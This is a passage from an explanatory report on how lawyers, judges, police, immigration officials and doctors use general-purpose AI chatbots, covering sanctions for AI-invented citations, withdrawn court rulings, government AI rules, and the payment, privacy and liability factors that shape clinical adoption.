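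Nippon relied on the older Illinois law, written for unlicensed individuals, rather than the 1917 ban on corporations, which Kalish considers the obvious fit. If Nippon loses, the stronger argument may therefore remain untested. If it wins, the decision would mainly affect people without lawyers, because a licensed lawyer who had ChatGPT draft the same 21 motions would not be practising without a licence, though a judge might object on other grounds.

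### Invented citations

Lawyers have repeatedly broken their duty to check. *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists court decisions worldwide that found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, usually a nonexistent case. One of the earliest entries is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York court dealt with fictitious cases from ChatGPT in June 2023. By 10 October 2026 the list had 2,184 entries, of which 1,492 were American (Vaquill AI).

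Most of the growth is recent. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland bar in July, gives yearly totals for the United States. The *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* from Vaquill AI, which sells legal software, counts American decisions involving a lawyer up to 10 October.

| Year | All US cases (Langham) | Monetary sanctions (Langham) | Disciplinary referrals (Langham) | US decisions involving a lawyer (Vaquill AI) |
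|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 37 | not given | not given | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 97 | 59 | 207 |
| 2026, part of year | 668 | 58 | 21 | 361 |

Many of the other cases involve people representing themselves, whom courts tend to let off with a warning. This is one reason there are far fewer monetary sanctions than cases. Another is that some courts have not yet decided on a penalty, so the apparent drop in 2026 may not last.

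Penalties for lawyers vary widely. American courts imposed about $145,000 in penalties in the first quarter of 2026, but only $250 of that in February (ComplexDiscovery). One court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 towards the other side's legal fees and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise (UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*). Georgia's Supreme Court barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

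Products built for legal work have caused the same trouble. Charlotin lists sanctions in April 2026 against lawyers who had used two of them, CoCounsel and LexisNexis's Protégé. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which legal research tools that look up sources before answering still invented or misstated information in 17% to 33% of answers. The products tested are now old, but a lawyer who switches from ChatGPT to a legal product still has to check the citations.

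The sanctions have probably not made lawyers use AI less. In the ABA's technology surveys, the share reporting AI use rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, just after *Mata* made headlines around the world. These figures predate the heavier penalties, but the number of cases has kept rising too. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had expected the publicity to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the mistake, and later called this naive. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders on AI use, formal ethics opinions and training courses.

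More cases don't prove that lawyers check less carefully. If use of AI grew faster than the number of cases, the error rate per AI-assisted filing could have fallen. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented citations, and Charlotin now offers software that detects them. Nobody seems to know how many AI-assisted filings were correct. The deterrent might be weak, because the United States has about 1.3 million lawyers and the courts caught a few hundred of them this year.

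The courts are mostly trying to change how lawyers check AI output, not whether they use AI. In a Maine case, a judge struck out a brief and ordered training for the lawyer and checking procedures for the firm. A state court rule amended in 2026 requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", which a lawyer can do even if a chatbot wrote the entire filing.

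### Where a licence still stops software

Licensing works best where a third party checks for the licence. A pharmacist won't dispense a prescription drug without authorisation from a licensed prescriber, so a patient can get a correct treatment plan from a chatbot and still be unable to buy the medicine. A court won't let software appear for a client. So only people can issue prescriptions or represent others in court, apart from exceptions such as Utah's.

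Nobody has to check a licence before an AI model gives advice. A licensed professional may take advice from any model and remains responsible for using it. The law as written is stricter about advice to the public, and it may yet stop companies from selling software as a therapist or a lawyer. But people who represent themselves in court can file a motion written by a chatbot, and people can talk to one about depression.

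## How officials use general-purpose models

Judges, police officers and immigration officials make decisions that can take away someone's liberty or right to stay in a country. Yet most public decisions have no equivalent of the FDA's clearance of medical devices, so no regulator has to approve a chatbot before an official consults it. The European Union comes closest to an exception. Its AI Act classes several government uses as high-risk, but the rules for those uses won't apply until December 2027.

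Officials are therefore a useful comparison group. If product approval were the main barrier to using AI in consequential work, officials ought to use AI more freely than doctors do.

### Rules that governments set for themselves

A government can attach conditions to its contract for a model or refuse to buy the model at all. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, set such conditions in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to write principles on truthfulness and political neutrality into their contracts for language models, and to give staff a way to report answers that violate them. These conditions can keep a model out of a department, but staff can open a free chatbot without a government contract, and a politically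 neutral model may still be bad at assessing disability claims.

Security rules have a similar limit. A US agency normally grants an "authorization to operate", in which a senior official accepts the security risk, before staff use a system on government networks. The agency can refuse to authorize a public chatbot and block its website. A caseworker then can't paste a claimant's file into the chatbot from a work computer, but can still use a phone to describe the case without the claimant's name and ask whether the claimant qualifies. The security review also doesn't assess the quality of the chatbot's answers.

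OMB's main rules on agencies' own use of AI are closer to an approval regime. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) defines AI as "high-impact" if its output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for deciding benefit claims, assessing the risk posed by asylum seekers or identifying criminal suspects. Before using high-impact AI, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment, which must be reviewed by someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system. The agency must also monitor the system, train the staff who operate it and, where appropriate, let people appeal. If it can't meet these requirements, it has to stop using the AI.

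This procedure is fairly demanding for a system that scores benefit claims. It constrains an official who asks a chatbot a question much less, because it applies only when the AI's output is a "principal basis" for the decision. Suppose a visa officer has ChatGPT list the inconsistencies in an applicant's story. If the officer refuses the visa because of that list, the use is presumably high-impact. If the officer rereads the interview, finds two of the inconsistencies convincing and adds three other reasons, the list may be just one of several inputs. Probably only the officer knows which of these happened.

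Agencies can't avoid OMB's high-impact label just by having a human oversee the decision. The FDA's exemption for decision-support software, by contrast, depends on a professional being able to check the advice.

Agencies largely oversee their own use of AI. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks or unacceptably impede critical operations, and small pilots are exempt if that officer certifies them. This was deliberate. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), accountability for AI would follow the existing process for government IT "instead of creating new layers of approvals".

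Agencies had to comply by 3 April 2026. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact uses and shut down four others, so the rules evidently have some effect. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security had posted no update. The Department of Energy relabelled Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general-purpose assistant at one of its laboratories, as not high-impact, which exempted it from the requirements. That is reasonable if staff use Copilot to tidy up emails, but it will also answer a manager who asks which employee to dismiss, a use that OMB might well consider high-impact.

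Courts write their own guidance. The Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025) sent interim guidance to all federal judges and their staff on 31 July 2025. It cautioned them against delegating decisions to AI and recommended that they verify everything AI produces and consider whether to disclose its use. The stated aim of these recommendations is to leave room for experiments. California's proposed rule let each court choose between prohibiting generative AI and adopting a policy on it by 15 December 2025. A judge on the state's AI task force presented the rule in *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work* (Hill, 2025).

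New York's courts went further with a policy announced in *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (New York State Unified Court System, 2025). According to CADE's *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use*, it covers personal devices that judges or employees use for official work. That addresses the problem of the caseworker's phone on paper, but a court administrator can't easily see what a clerk asks a chatbot at home.

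The oldest constraint is the duty to give reasons. In many legal systems, judges and officials have to explain decisions that affect people's rights, and a higher court can overturn a decision if the explanation is missing or irrational. A decision would be at risk of being overturned if the official's only reason was that a chatbot recommended it. The risk is much lower if the official asks a chatbot for arguments and adopts the good ones, because courts review the reasons and usually don't ask where they came from. Chatbots are very good at producing reasons, so an official could even use one to write a respectable justification for a refusal that really had some other cause.

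### Two rulings with invented details

The best-documented cases of officials using chatbots involve two US federal judges who withdrew rulings in July 2025. Both judges confirmed in writing what had happened, which makes these cases much better evidence than the story about US tariffs that Alexander mentioned.

On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate's court in Mississippi published a temporary order against a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the order named people who weren't parties to the case, misquoted the law and referred to declarations by four people who had nothing to do with the case. The state's lawyers asked the court to correct the order, and the court replaced it three days later.

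In a letter that October, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to synthesise public information about the case. Staff had then published an early draft without the usual checks.

The other judge, Julien Neals in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyer wrote to the court that the ruling contained misattributed quotations and errors about earlier decisions. The letter didn't mention AI, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. Neals withdrew the ruling and later explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, as Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reports.

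In both cases the other side's lawyers found the errors, but this did not reveal their source. In August, Wingate had described the mistakes as "clerical". Both judges gave their accounts of the AI use after Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask about it.

It isn't clear that AI changed the outcome of either case. Neals issued a corrected opinion in August and again refused to dismiss the lawsuit. Wingate maintains that the errors did not affect the core legal reasoning, but he may not be impartial about his own order.

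Neals already had a rule against using generative AI for legal research or drafting, but Fox News quotes him admitting that staff and interns had learned of it only verbally. He has since put the ban in writing. Wingate instead now requires a second clerk to review every draft and staff to attach a printed copy of each case it cites. Wingate's response seems better, because it also catches errors unrelated to AI and doesn't depend on interns admitting what they used.

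### Reports on the use of force

In a November 2025 opinion on the immigration crackdown in Chicago, Judge Sara Ellis noted that agents had been using ChatGPT to write use-of-force reports, which should record what the officer saw and did. According to Fortune (2025), one agent gave ChatGPT a brief description and several images and asked it to compile a narrative. The agent's body camera recorded the request.

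Ellis wrote in a footnote, quoted by the legal news site Above the Law, that the practice undermined the agents' credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports" when compared with the video. The footnote does not establish how many reports came from ChatGPT, and agents can misdescribe an encounter without its help. But when ChatGPT generates a report from one sentence and a few pictures, any other details are guesses. Even a plausible guess defeats the purpose of the report, because the court wants the agent's memory as evidence.

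OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 20 everyday uses of AI that agencies may report collectively, such as scheduling internal meetings and generating first drafts of documents. High-impact uses still need individual entries. An agency could easily treat drafting a use-of-force report as an everyday use, although a court may later rely on the report to decide whether an agent broke the law.

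### A football match that never happened

In October 2025, the authorities in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. A chief constable from another area told MPs, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that excluding all of a visiting team's supporters is rare. The decision relied partly on intelligence from West Midlands Police that included a reference to a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that had never taken place.

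Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told MPs that the force didn't use AI and that one person had found the match through a Google search. He then had to correct this evidence. According to the letter of apology quoted by Steerpike, the Spectator's political gossip column, the error "arose as a result of a use of Microsoft Copilot". Guildford retired in January 2026 under heavy pressure to resign.

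The following month, the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee found more inaccurate evidence from Copilot, according to *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (Harris, 2026). The committee also accused the force of "confirmation bias" and of failing to do "even basic due diligence", LBC reports. Copilot had apparently given false information to people who were already inclined to believe it. A colleague with a bad memory could have done the same, but would have been less likely to describe in detail a fixture that never existed.

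The Independent Office for Police Conduct (2026), the police complaints body, was still investigating officers, staff and Guildford when it wrote to the committee about the inquiry in August 2026.

### A language model in every asylum case

In all these cases, an individual seems to have turned to a chatbot and nobody checked the result properly. By contrast, the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, has built a general-purpose model into its routine work. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* describes two tools that run on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One lets staff ask questions about the government's information on applicants' home countries, and all asylum decision-makers have had it since July 2025. The other summarises asylum interviews, and the Home Office gave it to all caseworkers from April 2026.

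The Home Office removed 9% of the summaries from its pilot because they were inaccurate or incomplete. Nearly a quarter of caseworkers were not fully confident in the summaries. Open Rights Group reports that the error rate was higher in later spot checks than in the pilot, and that specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. The Home Office does not tell applicants that it has used AI on their case.

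Open Rights Group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions and sometimes overstates its case. It says the summaries have no quality assurance, but its own figures show a little. Still, it based its findings on ministers' answers and freedom of information requests, and the 9% comes from the Home Office's own evaluation.

A caseworker can compare a model's summary with the interview transcript and still makes the decision. But the summary saves time mainly when the caseworker doesn't read the whole transcript. If the summary leaves out a threat that the applicant described, the caseworker may have no reason to suspect that anything is missing. An invented court case is easier to catch because anyone can check whether the case exists.

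The official tools also lag behind the ones staff can use on their phones. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, nearly two years before the Home Office gave every caseworker the summarisation tool.

### How many judges use AI

Individual cases show that officials use these models, but not how many do. The best figures are for US federal judges. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 judges from a population of 1,738 in December 2025. Of the 112 who responded, 62% had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily.

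| Tool | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | Rarely | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw's AI research tools | 5.4% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 13.4% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 4.5% | 7.1% | 17.0% | 71.4% |
| CoCounsel | 1.8% | 6.3% | 7.1% | 5.4% | 79.4% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0% | 2.7% | 1.8% | 10.7% | 84.8% |
| Google Gemini | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.6% | 8.9% | 84.8% |

Judges used Westlaw and CoCounsel, which are built for legal work, more than general-purpose models, although no regulator had approved either kind. Judges probably trust a company whose database they have searched for years, and a court that already subscribes to Westlaw has little to decide when the company adds AI to it.

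Legal research was the most common task, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5%. Five judges said they used AI to inform decisions, and two said they used it to make them. The questionnaire didn't define making a decision, so those two judges could have meant anything from settling a scheduling question to reaching a verdict.

Some judges evidently weren't sure what counted as using AI. Fifteen said they didn't use it in their work, though a few questions earlier they had reported using one of the listed tools. Another judge used no AI tools but had a spouse who used them and passed on the research. These answers suggest that it is hard to measure how many judges use AI at all, and that a judge who says "never" may still be getting some help from it.

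Judges may know even less about AI use by their staff, who were responsible for it in both withdrawn rulings. Of the judges surveyed, 40% said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to under-report their staff's use than to over-report it.

A third of the judges permitted their staff to use AI, and 20% formally prohibited it. Another 18% discouraged it without banning it, and 24% had no official policy. In about four chambers out of ten, a clerk is neither clearly allowed nor clearly forbidden to use ChatGPT. Informal and sanctioned use are fairly easy to tell apart in a hospital with an approved list of software, but harder to tell apart in these chambers.

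The low response rate could have biased the results in either direction. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, while those who use it in ways they find embarrassing may have been less likely to. The results also don't cover police officers or civil servants, who work under different rules and mostly don't have clerks.

US agencies' public AI inventories do not fill this gap. An agency can list document drafting once for the whole organisation, so the entry looks the same whether ten employees or ten thousand use AI for it.

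### Bans and official tools

West Midlands Police responded to the Maccabi affair by suspending Copilot "until further notice". According to The JC, the acting chief constable also promised special training. The force had been using a chatbot while its chief constable told MPs that it used no AI, and banned it only after the harm was done. One might expect the opposite order, with an employer blocking chatbots at first and supplying an approved one later.

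Ireland has a narrower restriction. Civil servants there may use certain AI tools but may not use AI to generate answers to questions from members of parliament or the media, according to *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026). The rule clearly covers asking a chatbot to write the whole reply, but it is less clear whether an official may write a reply from an AI summary of a long file. The summary could contain the same mistakes as a chatbot's reply.

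In 2026 a British police force banned a chatbot for inventing a football match, but chatbots are becoming ordinary office tools elsewhere in the British government. Draft guidance for civil servants recommends lighter models such as Gemini Flash for simple questions, to reduce the environmental impact, and advises against sending chatbots unnecessary thank-you messages (InternetUA's *Не дякуйте ШІ* (2026)). It also reminds officials that they are still responsible for checking the output.

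It is much harder to establish whether a ban reduces use than whether an employer has imposed one. If West Midlands Police counted Copilot log-ins, the number would presumably fall to almost nothing, but some officers might have gone back to Google and others might have moved to ChatGPT on their own phones. An employer rather than a regulator would have caused that displacement, and the force would find it harder to detect than the original use. This is a good argument for supplying an official tool, since an employer can then keep records of what staff ask and check a sample of the answers. Judging by the Home Office's 0.3%, though, employers that have the records may still do little checking.

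### What the known cases can and cannot tell

The cases that become public are a biased sample. An official who asks ChatGPT for the best arguments against a draft decision, checks them and improves the draft leaves nothing for anyone to discover, so the public mostly hears about officials who didn't check.

Detection also depends on how closely other people examine a decision. Lawyers for the other side had every reason to read each line of the two withdrawn rulings. The Chicago agents were wearing cameras, and plaintiffs were challenging their use of force in court. A week before the Birmingham match, the Home Secretary had ordered an inspection of the police's role in decisions like the one made there (Cooke 2026, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*), and MPs and national newspapers were also investigating. A decision about a parking permit gets no such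 scrutiny, so an equally bad chatbot answer used there would probably have gone unnoticed.

The sample also over-represents errors that are easy to prove. It is much easier to show that a quotation or a football match was made up than to show that a chatbot steered an official towards one interpretation of the facts or left out a point in someone's favour. Journalists' collections have the same bias. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases in which AI-generated text or citations got into official or quasi-official documents, and its headline refers to the kinds of error that are easiest to spot.

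The known cases show that officials use general-purpose models in work that affects people's rights, sometimes against their employer's rules, and that ordinary review doesn't always catch the mistakes. They can't establish how often this happens. If the judges who answered the survey are typical, more than 1,000 federal judges had used an AI tool in their work by the end of 2025. Two had admitted that AI contributed to errors in a ruling. These figures don't show that the risk is tiny, because nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed or how many rulings involved AI.

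They also don't show that decisions made with AI are worse than decisions made without it. Judges and police officers made factual errors long before ChatGPT. For a fair comparison, reviewers would need to check a random sample of both kinds of decision without knowing which ones involved AI. The Home Office's pilot at least counted good summaries as well as bad ones, but a bad summary doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong decision.

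### Officials compared with clinicians

Officials face far fewer approval rules than clinicians, yet the federal judges don't seem to use AI more. The share using AI was 62% among the judges, compared with 72% among US physicians in the American Medical Association's survey. The gap in regular use looks much wider, since 22% of judges used AI at least weekly, compared with 74% of doctors in Wolters Kluwer's figures.

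These surveys asked different questions, and the doctors' figures include software that writes up consultations, which judges have little need for. Judges also have clerks to do research, and they publish their reasoning for hostile lawyers to examine. The comparison therefore can't rule out an effect from medical approval rules. But approval is unlikely to be the main reason professionals hesitate to ask a chatbot for advice, because judges also hesitate even though they face no such approval rules.

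The lack of an approval regime probably matters more when an institution wants to build AI into its procedures. The Home Office published its pilot results in April 2025 and gave the summarisation tool to every asylum caseworker a year later. It may have improved the tool in between, but it did not have to convince a regulator like the FDA that the error rate was low enough.

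## What else holds professional use back

US federal judges don't need a regulator's permission to use a chatbot, yet they seem to use AI less often than doctors do. Something else must be holding judges back, and some of the same things may also hold back doctors. The main candidates are payment, distrust, employers' rules, privacy law, patient-record systems and liability.

The evidence is best for payment, because researchers can count insurance claims. Distrust and employers' rules come next, since at least one small survey asked people why they didn't use AI. Privacy law and record systems could slow use in fairly clear ways, but few studies measure how much they do. The evidence that liability reduces use is mostly opinion, though liability gets a lot of attention.

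### Payment

American doctors and hospitals bill insurers using codes that the AMA maintains, and some AI services have their own codes. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023) searched a database of 11 billion claims for these codes. By then the FDA had authorised more than 500 AI devices, but billing was concentrated in a few services.

*AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found much the same among 16 million adults with commercial insurance. Between 2018 and 2023, only 8,272 of them, about one in 1,900, received an AI service that the researchers could identify by code. Annual use grew about twentyfold, but only from 335 services to 6,939. Three quarters of the services were a single test that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan.

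The newest figures come from Serif Health, which sells data on health care prices. Pajerowski (2026), in *AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, tracked 48 billing codes in a sample of claims and found that the number of patients per month rose from 6,300 in January 2024 to almost 17,000 in December 2025. About 1,000 providers a month were billing for these services, while more than 200,000 organisations had agreed prices for them with insurers. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the provider count comes from a sample and many of the organisations may have no use for services such as heart scans. Still, it suggests that a lack of contracts with insurers is not the main obstacle.

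Clearance alone evidently leads to little billing. Use is higher than billing, because many AI tools, including those built into scanners, have no billing code of their own. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, a review of AI in gastroenterology, notes that several AI systems for colonoscopy have regulatory approval in the US but that Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, has no general payment for using them. Hospitals usually absorb the cost.

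A code doesn't guarantee payment either. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* explains that temporary codes, which cover emerging services, let doctors document their use of AI without promising payment. Medicare has denied about 53% of radiologists' claims for AI since 2018, according to Radiology Business' *AI-generated reports cut read times* (2025). Morton's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* reports that radiologists received $8 million between 2018 and 2023 and missed out on another $16.4 million. But the denied claims are evidence of use, since radiologists presumably ran the software before billing for it. Non-payment may discourage a hospital from renewing its subscription, but it doesn't stop everyone from using AI.

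Experience with other medical technologies suggests that payment affects adoption. Rapid molecular tests for respiratory viruses became routine in many hospitals after they got billing codes and studies showed that they shortened hospital stays (*Advances in Point-of-Care Infectious Disease Diagnostics*), though it is hard to separate the two effects. In the early 2000s, Medicare and many other insurers paid for software that helped radiologists read mammograms, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Payment may have helped to spread a tool that didn't work, since later studies found that it produced more false positives without detecting more cancers (Straight Arrow News, *Move fast and heal things?*).

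Poor reimbursement probably discourages the use of cleared products much more than the use of the general-purpose chatbots that doctors might choose instead. A doctor can't bill an insurer for asking ChatGPT about a rash, but the question costs almost nothing.

### Distrust

The most direct evidence on trust is the reasons non-users give for not using AI, but it comes from very few people. Among the 18 Atlanta hospitalists who didn't use AI, twice as many said they preferred other resources as said they doubted its accuracy. That preference could reflect distrust or habit.

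Doctors who distrust AI may still use it. In the AMA's 2026 survey, most physicians used AI, although 88% were concerned about losing skills. That concern was greatest among those who had practised for ten years or less (Pennic (2026), in *AMA Survey*).

Doctors also have reason to be wary of cleared devices. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. It linked 34 devices to registered prospective trials, and found only three that anyone had evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital.

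But a lack of evidence doesn't seem to deter buyers much. Medical Brief, covering a 2025 report from a summit held by the medical journal JAMA, quotes the observation that "the tools that are most adopted have been least evaluated". This may be because the popular tools do work that doctors can easily check, such as drafting a note about a conversation they have just had.

Distrust of AI would exist even without an approval regime, and a good regime might reduce it. Physicians in the AMA's survey wanted evidence of safety before expanding their use of AI. Requiring more convincing evidence for clearance could delay products but lead more doctors to use them once they were on sale.

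### Employers' rules

An employer can ban a tool, publish a list of approved tools or block a website on its network. A network block works well on hospital computers, but a doctor can still reach the site on a phone with its own data connection.

The Atlanta survey gives a rough idea of how much an employer's silence matters. Seven of the non-users said the hospital had not provided or endorsed AI. If an endorsement had persuaded all seven, use among the respondents would have risen from 67% to 80%. That estimate is probably too high, because some of them may have had other reasons. A ban might have had a larger effect than silence.

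Evidence on whether professionals obey bans is mostly anecdotal. Judge Neals's intern used ChatGPT despite a ban, and Swedish physicians used it without their employers' authorisation. These cases show that some people break the rules, but nobody counted those who complied. Log-in records from a hospital's network wouldn't fully measure compliance, because they would miss anyone who had switched to a phone.

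Employers' procedures probably slow the use of sanctioned tools more than informal use. The AMA's eight-step guide for health systems adopting AI starts with making executives accountable, then covers writing a policy, evaluating vendors and preparing staff (Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems*). A hospital that follows all eight steps could easily spend months deciding on a tool that its doctors can already access. In the AMA's survey, 85% of physicians wanted doctors to be consulted. This may take longer still, but it could prevent the hospital from buying a tool that nobody uses.

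*AI-Enabled Technologies and Biomarker Analysis for the Early Identification of Autism* describes diagnostic tools that the FDA has authorised. Before adopting them widely, health systems may still want to validate them internally, reach agreements with insurers and connect them to patient records. Much of an employer's caution therefore doesn't depend on approval.

### Privacy law

Under HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health information, a hospital generally needs a special contract with any company that handles identifiable patient information on its behalf. A doctor's personal chatbot account doesn't come with one, so pasting a patient's full record into it would probably break the law. Asking about a middle-aged man with chest pain usually would not, as long as nothing in the question could identify him.

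Privacy law restricts summarising records, writing letters and transcribing consultations much more than it restricts asking for possible diagnoses. Yet British GPs, who work under their own strict data protection law, use AI mainly for paperwork. This suggests that contracts with suppliers, or doctors' willingness to remove patients' names, can overcome much of the obstacle. In the AMA's survey, physicians worried much more about privacy when their institution had not supplied the tool, but the survey didn't measure how many avoided AI because of this.

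Contracts between hospitals and AI suppliers take work to negotiate. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) points out that HIPAA and a related law apply to patient information in AI systems but don't address the new questions these systems raise. One such question is whether a supplier may use a hospital's data to improve its models. Hospitals want suppliers to cover any losses from misused data, but according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, suppliers may resist, especially if they use the data to improve models for other clients.

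Hospitals that supply AI tools also risk being sued. In April 2026, plaintiffs sued two large Californian health systems in *Washington v. Sutter Health and MemorialCare*, according to the advisory firm EisnerAmper. They allege that AI scribes recorded, transmitted and processed patients' conversations without consent, and they want to represent patients nationwide. EisnerAmper describes another complaint whose generically named defendants include informatics staff and employees who deal with vendors. These are only allegations, but they could make the people who install such tools more careful.

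An AI scribe would need the same contract and consent whether or not the FDA had cleared it. Privacy law can even favour informal use, because an anonymous question typed into a phone creates far less legal exposure than a scribe that records every consultation in a hospital.

### Patient-record systems

A chatbot outside the patient record has only the information the doctor types in. The doctor has to pick out the relevant facts, leave out anything that identifies the patient, and copy any useful part of the answer back into the record. This work may be worthwhile for a puzzling case but not for a routine one. A tool inside the record can retrieve the patient's history, run for every patient, and place a draft where the doctor is already working.

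This may help explain why most of the AI users in Atlanta asked for possible diagnoses only occasionally, and why clinical questions were rare in the Chinese logs.

Epic's sepsis tool best illustrates how widely a tool built into hospitals' record systems can spread. Hundreds of US hospitals began using it between 2017 and 2021, Straight Arrow News reports, and the independent evaluation that exposed its failings came only in 2021. It probably helped a lot that Epic also supplied the hospitals' record system. But this is a single example, with no comparison to a similar tool that hospitals had to install separately. OpenEvidence's offer of a free connection to hospital records could provide a better test, if the company or its customers publish figures on use before and after connecting.

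Connecting software to patient records is difficult mostly for technical and commercial reasons, but approval can add to the difficulty. A tool that retrieves continuous readings from a patient's monitor no longer qualifies for the decision-support exemption. The AMA explains that federal rules also require developers of record systems to give physicians certain information about the AI in those systems. A general-purpose chatbot in a separate browser window is not part of such a system.

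### Liability

If a doctor follows bad advice from an AI model and harms a patient, the patient will probably sue the doctor or the hospital. Developers usually disclaim liability in their user agreements. Straight Arrow News suggests that the risk of lawsuits "could slow the uptake" of AI, and quotes a Harvard researcher as saying that developers can't be made liable, at least for now. The researcher's claim seems too strong, since OpenAI is already defending a wrongful-death suit over ChatGPT's conversations with a teenager, although the family may not win.

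KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026) argues that clinicians lose trust in a company when they see that its terms put all the risk of the model's mistakes on their licences. This is plausible, particularly for its example of software that writes suicide risk assessments. But the article is an opinion piece and gives no figures on how many clinicians refused a product for this reason.

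Physicians in the AMA's survey ranked a clear liability framework as their highest regulatory priority, but their reported use of AI rose sharply between 2023 and 2026 while liability remained unsettled. Liability may have more influence on how doctors use AI than on whether they use it. Following a chatbot's advice adds little legal risk when the advice agrees with normal practice, and much more when it doesn't. Fear of a lawsuit would then discourage the uses in which AI changes a patient's treatment, and surveys that only count users wouldn't show this.

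Court decisions would help clarify the legal risk, but few, if any, seem to involve a doctor misled by a chatbot. Malpractice insurers could make doctors considerably more reluctant to use uncleared tools by refusing to cover harm from them, but there is little good public evidence on insurers' terms. Legal risk might also come to encourage the use of AI. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that the standard of care, meaning what courts expect of a reasonable doctor, may come to include AI. A doctor could then be sued for not consulting it.

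Doctors' groups are trying to move some of the risk to developers. The AMA's framework would divide responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and the AMA objects to indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which specify who covers whose losses (Bruce 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Vaidya reports that provider groups made a similar request to the FDA in October 2026. The FDA could require developers to do more testing and monitoring, but state courts and legislatures mostly decide who compensates an injured patient.

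Congress could change who is liable when AI causes harm. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers for defective design, failure to warn and broken warranties, according to Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care*. A separate draft from March 2026 would sometimes treat those who deploy AI as developers if they "substantially modify" a system or "intentionally misuse" it. A hospital that adapted a general-purpose model might therefore take on more liability under the draft. The draft could also lead to disputes over whether a doctor misuses a chatbot by asking it for a diagnosis when its terms forbid that.

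Clearance may help a doctor defend the choice of a tool, so liability's effect on use could depend partly on approval. But in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that 510(k) clearance generally doesn't block patients' state-law claims against a manufacturer. Users also have some duties whether or not a tool is cleared. For example, federal anti-discrimination rules require physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms.

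### How approval can work through payers and buyers

None of the Atlanta non-users mentioned FDA approval as a reason for avoiding AI. Approval may still reduce their use without their noticing, because it affects the companies and institutions that decide which tools reach them.

Payment is the clearest route by which FDA rules could limit use. The AMA gives a service a permanent billing code only if every device it needs has any FDA clearance or approval the law requires. A company without the necessary clearance therefore has little chance of regular insurance income. It may never finish its product, and a survey of doctors would not pick up that loss. Woebot's founder described something similar when she blamed the FDA's requirements for the company's closure. Hospital lawyers could have the same effect by rejecting an uncleared product before any doctor sees it.

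How often buyers insist on clearance is mostly guesswork, but hospitals' behaviour suggests that they generally don't. The medical centre described in The Atlantic had introduced many generative AI products, none with FDA approval for medical use. Hundreds of hospitals installed Epic's sepsis tool without waiting for an independent evaluation, let alone a trial.

The American Hospital Association (AHA), which has nearly 5,000 member organisations, has taken a similar position. In an August 2026 letter to the FDA, AHA (2026) wrote that its members use decision-support software to produce recommendations for individual patients, and that it had long urged the agency not to create barriers to its use. It asked the FDA to make permanent its tolerance of software that gives a single recommendation. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that hospitals refuse to use software without clearance.

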